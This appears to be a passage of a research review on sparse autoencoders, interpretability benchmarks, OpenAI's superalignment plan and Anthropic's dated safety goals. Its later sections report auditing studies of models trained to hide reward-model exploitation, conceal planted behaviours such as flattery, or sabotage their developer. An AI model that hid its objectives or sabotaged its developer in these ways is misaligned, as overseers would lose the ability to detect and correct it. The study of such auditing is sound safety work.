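Here x is the list of activations, and the SAE learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The encoder turns x into a much longer list, z, in which the function f sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, or 32 for every activation in x. The decoder stores one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by its feature's value, and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.

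Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. Some designs instead penalize the number of active features or cap it.

Suppose the list has only two entries, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the SAE has stored three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly by giving the first two features the values 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8λ, or by giving the third feature a value of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. The penalty favours the second solution, which uses one feature instead of two. Researchers hope that training with this penalty on hundreds of millions of words will lead each feature to represent a single concept.

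An SAE is trained without concept labels, so people have to name its features afterwards. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can test the description by checking whether a model can use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. They can also fix the feature at a high value while the model generates text and check whether the expected topic appears.

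### What researchers hoped for

The most ambitious hope for sparse autoencoders was a complete list of the concepts a model uses. A developer could search that list for concepts related to deceiving people, and finding none would be real evidence of safety. Some researchers call this plan enumerative safety. It works only if the list includes every important concept and the labels are accurate.

In the DeepMind team's 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a weaker hope, that an imperfect understanding of a model might still be enough to debug a strange failure or tell whether the model is only pretending to be aligned.

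Neither hope is easy to check, because nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's. Researchers therefore relied on proxies, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. But an SAE can score well on reconstruction without finding anything the model uses.

The obvious baseline to compare with an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "yes" if the sum is high enough. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher records the model's activations on requests labelled harmful or harmless and fits the weights. This is fast and takes little compute, but it needs labels, so the researcher must already know what to look for. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows.

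### Casper's ten predictions

In a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, Stephen Casper had been arguing that interpretability tools must prove useful in practice. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain and gave each a probability. The paper came out later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Casper (2024) scored it against his list the same day in *EIS XIII*. The table paraphrases the list's full wording, which is preserved in the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

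| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down to test their meaning | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Adjusting a model through its SAE features beats standard methods of fine-tuning | 20% | No |
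| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| Finding and removing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, competitively | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Using an SAE to spot unusual inputs without examples of them | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
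| Making arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

Casper expected the first three because other researchers had already done similar things. Most of the rest would have shown that SAEs could compete with other techniques. For several, he named the method an SAE would have to beat, such as filtering the training data or using an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty.

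Casper's scoring rule gave Anthropic 1 − p points for achieving something he had rated at probability p, and −p points for not achieving it. Anthropic earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points for the three successes and lost exactly 1 point for the seven misses combined, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

The rule amounts to subtracting the number of items expected from the number achieved. Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74, and Anthropic achieved three. If the ten items were independent, his figures would imply a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen, and a 25% chance that the first three would happen and the rest would not, which was the most likely combination. Casper noted that everything he had rated above 50% happened and nothing below it did. The score shows that he forecast the paper well, but it is weak evidence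 about whether SAEs are a good method, because he had already expected a single paper to lack the other seven results.

The list was more useful as a statement of what counts as progress. Casper wrote it before he saw the paper and, unlike MIRI, was not grading his own work. But Anthropic had not agreed to the test, and nothing at the company depended on it. Casper began to wonder whether safety washing (presenting work as more helpful to safety than it is) explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. The scorecard cannot settle that, because a company that wanted to learn whether SAEs work on large models could have published the same paper as one that wanted good publicity.

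### Objections to the scorecard

Several readers defended Anthropic's choice of experiment. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on larger models, and that outsiders could run Casper's other tests but not that one, since they had no access to Claude's internals. Another asked why changing the model's behaviour by turning features up did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had started from features they had already found, whereas a fair test would start from a fixed list of changes and see whether SAEs could make them. The researchers had also not compared the results with other ways of changing a model.

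Casper had blamed Anthropic's presentation for others' claim that interpretability was solved. Readers pointed out that the claim came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Anthropic's researchers had said plainly how much work remained. Casper called these points basically fair, but thought that sweeping statements about "interpretable features" had contributed to the misunderstanding.

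The test's wording was also a weakness. In October 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, objected that the contents of the "next paper" depend on how a team divides its results between papers. He wrote that if his own team achieved any one of the eight, it would probably publish that result in a separate paper. He recommended asking what would happen by a certain date.

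People on Manifold bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's original ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The answer was no. Since the first three had already happened, a "yes" required five of the seven hard items within a year, so even most people who thought SAEs were promising would have expected a "no". A bet on whether anyone would achieve even one of the seven against a strong baseline would have been more informative.

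### How the DeepMind team designed its test

The DeepMind team had released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, and wanted to know whether SAEs deserved more of its time. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about, that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

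The Google DeepMind team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, including requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns that hold only in its training examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to be less prone to this. If one feature represented violence and another represented attempts to trick the model, a classifier built from them should still work on unfamiliar requests.

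The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, tuned for conversation. The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They combined some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts that a classifier reacting only to alarming words would get wrong, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text.

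The researchers trained on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. For instance, a harmless prompt might ask for a word count in training and for synonyms in the test.

The score, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

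### What the test found

The linear probe scored 1.0 on both training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers built on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Classifiers built on about 20 features matched the linear probe on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team then checked whether its SAEs were at fault. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data and also tried training new ones from scratch. This closed only about half the gap. In another experiment, the team gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with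 the improved ones. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means ranking about 49 pairs in 1,000 wrongly instead of one. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful intent.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful requests were all instructions. A classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

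The results revealed a weakness in the design. The linear probe baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE to beat it. The researchers had said that coming close would count in the SAE's favour if it worked in a substantially different way, but they had not expected the probe to do so well.

### What was fixed before the experiment

Smith and colleagues described their reasoning in the same report as their results, so the order of events rests on their own account.

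| Choice | When the team made it |
|---|---|
| Judge SAEs on a practical task against well-made baselines | Before |
| Predict that SAE classifiers would do better on unfamiliar requests | Before |
| Count beating the probe, or coming close in a different way, as success | Before, with no figure for "close" |
| Remove formatting differences from the data | During, after SAE features revealed them |
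| Train the SAEs on conversations | During, after disappointing results |
| Decide how much a failure should count against SAEs | After |
| Cut back the research | After |

This was a real test but not a kill criterion, because it had no deadline and the team had not said what it would do if SAEs lost. The team also judged its own work, though the measurements left little room for favorable interpretation. The largest change during the experiment was an attempt to help the SAEs. Adjusting a method after a bad result often makes a weak method look strong, so the SAEs' failure is more convincing because they lost even with the adjustment.

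In 2024 Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on the team, opened a prediction market on whether anyone would use SAEs or a similar technique to beat the baselines on a practical task within a year. That October, traders put the chance at 63%, which Casper, the critic, thought was too low. The failure was therefore not what informed people had expected, although Nanda had not tied any decision to the outcome.

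The team wrote that its own results were disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". It cut back work on improving SAEs partly because other experiments on classification, removing dangerous knowledge from models and changing their behaviour had also gone badly. In addition, most of the successes with clear comparisons came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of computer code. Researchers had also found that some features failed to respond to much of what their labels described, and that some concepts had no corresponding feature.

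The researchers kept SAEs as a tool but moved their effort to other questions, such as what changes inside a model during further training and what happens inside models trained to be deceptive. They still thought it crucial to interpret the concepts in a model's activations. In terms of the levels of failure, they had given up on a method, at least for the time being, but not on the agenda. They also suspected that the whole field was putting too much effort into SAEs.

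### Kantamneni's 113 datasets

The largest of the parallel experiments, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025), was also the most careful about baselines. The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer from a model's activations. Some questions were simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others were hard, such as whether a headline had made the front page.

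With plenty of balanced data, a linear probe should do well, so the researchers concentrated on four conditions in which they thought SAE features might help:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- **Label noise:** the researchers deliberately flipped up to half of the labels.
- **Covariate shift:** the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance because they were in another language. The researchers had eight datasets of this kind.

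For the first two conditions, the researchers imitated a practitioner who has several methods available and picks whichever does best on validation data. They called this set of methods a quiver of arrows. They then added SAE classifiers to the quiver and measured whether the practitioner's results on new data improved. This guards against the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the one that does best on the final test, when some will look good by luck. For the other two conditions, where validation data would mislead the practitioner, they compared an SAE classifier directly with a standard linear probe.

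Averaged over the datasets, SAEs gave no meaningful advantage in any condition, even though the practitioner often chose one. Under covariate shift, SAEs generally did worse than the linear probe, and one case suggests why. A feature that recognised mentions of a living room scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a feature for the two English words than for the concept.

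The researchers also examined an encouraging result from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues had found that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting dangerous biology questions. They had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's team had used only its value at the last word. When the team copied the Anthropic approach on 60 of its datasets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last word. The SAEs' share fell to 8.7% when the team compared them with a linear probe that could also draw on the whole text.

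The researchers made two discoveries that seemed to require SAEs, but later found that they could reach the same conclusions by looking at the texts on which an ordinary linear probe was most active. In the first, an SAE feature showed that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled, and a panel of language models later judged that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the second, a feature showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

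Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a list of a model's true concepts might give a classifier only a small advantage, so they do not treat their work as a final judgment on SAEs. They mainly recommend that researchers put as much effort into the baseline as into their own method.

### How much the failures add up to

The DeepMind team reasoned that no single failure counts for much but several do, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a good method would win a comparison like this 40% of the time and a poor one 10%. One loss lowers a 50% estimate that the method is good only to 40%, while three independent losses lower it to 23%.

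These failures were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind test and the study of 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, co-wrote the work on removing dangerous knowledge. Both classification studies relied mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a flaw in that collection would have affected both, although Kantamneni's team repeated its main results with another company's model. But the shared researchers had built SAEs themselves and had reason to hope the SAEs would win. Based on the studies of escalation, such people would be expected to find excuses for a bad result, but these researchers did not.

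Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, objected to the test itself. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with every concept named and nothing missing, might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than a linear probe. In his view, the team had tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be wrong however good SAEs are. He also argued that when a method that ignores the model's concepts beats SAEs, the result is as much evidence against interpretability as a whole as against SAEs.

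A member of the team replied that the result was only one of several reasons for the decision, and that he would have been satisfied with a classifier that performed nearly as well as the linear probe. He took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had conceded part of the point, writing that they were now much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should outperform the probe. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly, which better training might fix.

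In the same discussion, another reader pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. A linear probe learns the human concept because it is trained on those labels. An SAE might find the model's concept and score worse than the probe for that reason, even though the model's concept is the one a safety researcher needs to understand. The reader suggested testing whether an SAE could predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

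### Whether the decision has held up

The 2026 evidence supports the decision to stop refining SAEs by the usual measures. Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial data with 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. In their more realistic version, some features were common and others rare. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. A model may rarely deceive anyone, so an SAE could easily miss a feature for deception.

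The team then compared ordinary SAEs on real models with versions in which it kept some parts at or near their random starting values. In the version that did best, each feature's direction started out random and could turn at most about 37 degrees during training.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether a written description predicts what activates a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
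| Answering a question from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Nearly everyone would pass these tests if they were used as milestones. The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because 37 degrees still leaves plenty of room to learn. When the researchers froze the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing scores dropped to about 0.6, so training does achieve something. They call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

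On the other side, Jørgensen and Hansen revisited AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means making a model bring a chosen topic into its answers. Wu and colleagues, who introduced AxBench, had found that simple methods beat SAEs, one of the SAE failures that influenced DeepMind. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The combined score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

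Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels had hurt the SAEs' performance. They matched features to the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom elsewhere got that label. They also chose separately how strongly to turn up each feature. On several of the websites, SAEs now did about as well as LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model.

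This improves on the 2025 result, but asking the model to mention the topic still worked better. The new procedure also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it tested SAEs on topics for which they were known to have a suitable feature, much like the hand-picked edits Casper had objected to. The simpler topics also helped ordinary prompting. Because the procedure needs labelled posts, it loses the main advantage of SAEs, which is that they work without labels.

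The best case for SAEs is that they can discover unknown concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that SAEs are powerful for this purpose but may be weak at acting on known concepts, and that this distinction explains why some studies of SAEs succeed and others fail. A linear probe cannot discover unknown concepts unaided, because someone has to supply its labels. A researcher who has never suspected that question marks identify a dataset will not train a probe to look for them.

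The DeepMind test did not measure this ability, since it gave the team's classifiers the concept to look for. Smith and colleagues had singled out debugging as the most promising use for SAEs. So the decision looks right for the work the team stopped, which was mostly about improving reconstruction and sparsity. The 2026 papers do not show SAEs beating the best available method on a task that matters in practice, and it is still unclear whether SAEs are better than the alternatives at discovery. Kantamneni's grammar and punctuation examples are a reason for caution, because in both cases an SAE made the discovery first, but a simpler method turned out to be capable of it.

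### Choosing the test task

A team can avoid some of these arguments by estimating, before it runs a test, how well a perfect version of its method would do. If even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, as Marks believes, a loss is weak evidence about the quality of a real SAE. The answer would have been uncomfortable for this team, because its confidence that a few clean features would generalise better rested on an assumption about harmful intent that it came to doubt. Running the baseline first would also have helped, because the team could have seen the linear probe score 0.999 and looked for a harder task before working on SAEs.

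The task should also test the advantage claimed for the method. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where researchers cannot collect data that separates good behaviour from bad. One of his examples is in effect ARC's human simulator. People cannot correctly label cases they are mistaken about, so a probe trained on their labels might learn either to report the truth or to repeat what people believe. Someone who could read the model's concepts might tell the two apart.

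Marks and his co-authors had tried a small version of this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that a person judged to be about gender, without needing data in which gender did not predict profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, since a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

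A fair test of SAEs for discovery needs hidden flaws that the organisers already know. They could plant a different flaw in each of 20 datasets or models and give them to two teams with equal skill and time. One team would use SAEs. The other could use linear probes, search the training data and talk to the models. Semantic search of the training data has already proved a strong baseline in a similar exercise that Marks took part in. The organisers would state in advance how many more flaws the SAE team must find to justify more work on SAEs.

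The DeepMind team later turned its preference for practical tasks and strong baselines into general rules for interpretability research. It has also said it might return to SAEs if it saw an especially important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's main faults. It did not say how much progress would be significant, but a clear win in a test like this one would be one way to define it.

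## Dated goals at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a date for one of their largest research goals, but neither included a test that would show whether the company had reached it. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to find out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, had a clear test for sparse autoencoders but no deadline.

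### Four years to align superintelligence

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Chatbots learn to behave well largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected RLHF to fail for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which the company believed could arrive within the decade.

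Instead of aligning such a system directly, the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at the job as a human, and then use vast amounts of computing power to let it do the rest. The host of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview about the plan, added that this researcher would have to be trustworthy. That matters a great deal because a subtly misaligned researcher would be designing the safety methods for every system after it.

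OpenAI listed several steps towards the first automated researcher and promised computing power for the work. The last column gives an estimate of what someone outside the company could verify.

| Part of the plan | What OpenAI would do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Use AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard for them | Partly, on tasks with known answers |
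| Generalisation | Learn how models extend human supervision to tasks people can't supervise | Partly, on tasks with known answers |
| Robustness | Automate the search for bad behaviour | Only where someone already knows what is there to find |
| Automated interpretability | Automate the search for bad internals | Only where someone already knows what is there to find |
| Adversarial testing | Train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its methods catch them | Yes, if outsiders plant the misalignment |
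| Computing power | Devote 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 over four years | No, only OpenAI has the figures |

OpenAI attached no threshold to any of these. Unusually, it did name an outside judge for the goal as a whole, writing in a footnote that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments "that convince the machine learning and safety community". But that community has no way to give a verdict, and some of its members, such as MIRI's leaders, doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time. OpenAI could have named ten researchers, including several sceptics, and said how many had to be convinced. In the same footnote, OpenAI wrote only one sentence about failure, hoping that its findings would then help everyone "plan appropriately".

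The promise of compute was ambiguous, though it looks like the firmest part of the plan. OpenAI did not say whether the 20% was a yearly rate or a total to spread over the four years. The 20% also applied only to the compute the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and about 1% after four.

### What weak supervisors can teach strong models

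The team's main published evidence, on generalisation, came five months after the announcement. Because nobody can yet experiment with people supervising a superintelligence, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for the people and a large one for the superintelligence.

The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find out the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovered:

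performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

| Task | Plain training on the weak labels | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% recovered, and often over 50% for the largest students | For the widest gap, a median of nearly 80%, up from about 25% |
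| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the gap in size was small | Better, when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Better after extra training without labels, but still far from the ceiling |

Student models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, which Burns and colleagues say was not an obvious result. They attribute this to the large model having already learned a lot from its training text, so the labels only need to specify the task. But the method did worst on the third task, predicting which answers people will prefer, and that task is the closest to real alignment work. RLHF trains a chatbot to score well with a reward model that makes these predictions, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman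 models.

The big improvement on language tasks came from rewarding the student during training for trusting its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the label. This makes sense if the student is only better informed than its supervisor, but it would be a bad idea if the student had aims of its own, and the experiment did not include such a student. OpenAI's announcement had already mentioned that models might learn to detect and undermine their supervision.

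The researchers also saw students learn their supervisors' mistakes, the failure that ARC calls the human simulator. On the language tasks, stopping training at the ideal moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman task. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues warn, however, that imitating people may be much easier for future models than imitating a small model was for these students. The students' earlier training data also included a great deal of text by competent humans, and therefore examples of ceiling-level performance.

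The experiment has several features of a good milestone. It measures a score against a baseline and a ceiling, and the team released its code and kept its largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development. But the team did not publish in advance what score would count as success or failure, and the measure cannot be computed for the superhuman tasks that matter, because no ceiling is available for them. An unsound agenda could also have produced much of the result, since the student models' pretraining alone might explain it.

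*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalise well, and its confidence has to match its accuracy. In the case OpenAI cared about, the supervisors are people who judge work they do not understand, so they are likely to fall short on both.

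### How the team ended

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that about six people familiar with the team's work, speaking anonymously, said it never received the promised compute. The promise was ambiguous, so the exact shortfall is hard to determine, but none of them described it as small.

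The team had existed for about 10 of its planned 48 months. The project failed, but this is almost no evidence about the method, because nobody found out whether an automated alignment researcher could work. OpenAI could have provided a simple check by publishing the team's share of its computing power every quarter. Outsiders could then have seen the problem before the end of 2023.

The deadline is July 2027. OpenAI still has the announcement on its website, with the four-year goal and the names of the two leaders, and has not added a note about what happened to the team.

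### Anthropic's consequence and Anthropic's date

In March 2023, two years before it set a dated goal, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay that sketched scenarios in which alignment ranged from fairly easy to practically impossible. If the evidence pointed to the worst case, Anthropic would see its role as showing that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and sounding the alarm, so that institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. This falls short of a kill criterion for alignment research as a whole because the essay did not name the evidence that would trigger it. The essay also warned that the signs might be hard to spot.

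In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more confident about a more ambitious prediction, saying he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, a kind of brain scan for AI could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal seems to be based more on when those systems might arrive than on the pace of the research.

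Anthropic's deadline of "by 2027" allows 20 months if it means before the year begins and 32 if it means before the year ends. The rest of the goal's wording is even more open to interpretation.

Checking whether a tool finds "most" problems requires a full list of them. Nobody has one for a real model, so a test has to use deliberately planted problems. "Reliably" could describe either the average result or the result for each problem, and these can be very different. Suppose a model has ten hidden problems. One tool always finds the same five and never the others, while a second tool finds each of the ten half of the time. Both find five on average, but after four independent attempts the second will have found about nine and the first still only five. More attempts also bring more false alarms. A tool that wrongly flags a sound model in 5% of attempts will do so at least once in four attempts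 about 19% of the time.

Amodei's goal is also specifically about interpretability, so a test of it needs a baseline. A checkable version might require auditors with interpretability tools to find at least 15 of 20 problems planted by outsiders, each in nine out of ten attempts, while wrongly flagging no more than one in ten sound models. They would also have to find clearly more of the problems than equally skilled auditors without those tools.

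### The auditing game

In the same essay, Amodei describes a small exercise of this kind that Anthropic had already run. A red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and blue teams tried to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this auditing game, four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so.

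Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and Amodei notes that some of them made productive use of interpretability. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or its training data. The game therefore showed that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the winning teams had access to both the internals and the training data. It also tested only one model with one flaw, so it provides no evidence about "most" problems.

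People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played it instead. An agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and looking inside it found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the figures may overstate their ability.

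A larger test gave a less favourable picture of interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of an open model made by Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, producing 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

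| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's next message, many times over | 53.2% |
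| A helper that had the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all prompted the model in unusual ways, without looking inside it. Interpretability tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training they made the investigator slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where they raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the prompting tools reached 15 in 16 on that model.

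This probably explains part of the disagreement with the earlier game. The method of planting behaviours through documents came from the 2025 game, so that game used a type of model on which interpretability does fairly well. Whether interpretability can meet Amodei's goal depends heavily on how the problem got into the model, and nobody knows which method of planting resembles how real problems arise. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually.

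The figures are still not conclusive evidence against interpretability. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it often misused good evidence. When the autoencoder's features pointed to programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of the same tool. The benchmark also favours every tool, because all 56 models have a hidden problem and it therefore cannot measure how often an auditor accuses a sound model. "Reliably" should mean avoiding false accusations as well as finding real problems.

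*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that did include harmless models. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to tell them apart, with help from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. He classified all five correctly. Someone guessing at random, but knowing that there were three saboteurs, would do so one time in ten.

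Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three. It had found incriminating conversations with the other two, but its average scores and summary obscured them because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The test is therefore close to a bare minimum. It also tests Anthropic's audits in general, because the evidence came from conversations and not from the model's internals.

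### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing dated goals with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) calls these public goals a "forcing function", meant to get many departments working towards the same thing. Anthropic updates a log of changes, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can see what changed. Few of the other agendas have such a clear record.

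| Goal | Due | What was to follow | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Within six weeks, a new goal or an announcement that there would be none | Report finished 29 March, no new goal, announced 5 May |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Further goals and dates for each | Two under way by 2 April |
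| First phase of a trial of extremely secure working | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | A decision on next steps within two weeks | "Broadly" achieved |
| Prototype for proving which model wrote an output | 30 September 2026 | Nothing stated | Achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Nothing stated | Achieved by 8 July |
| Alignment audits and checks on training data | 1 October 2026 | Nothing stated | Retired 19 October |
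| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that match outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Nothing stated | Achieved 6 October 2026 |

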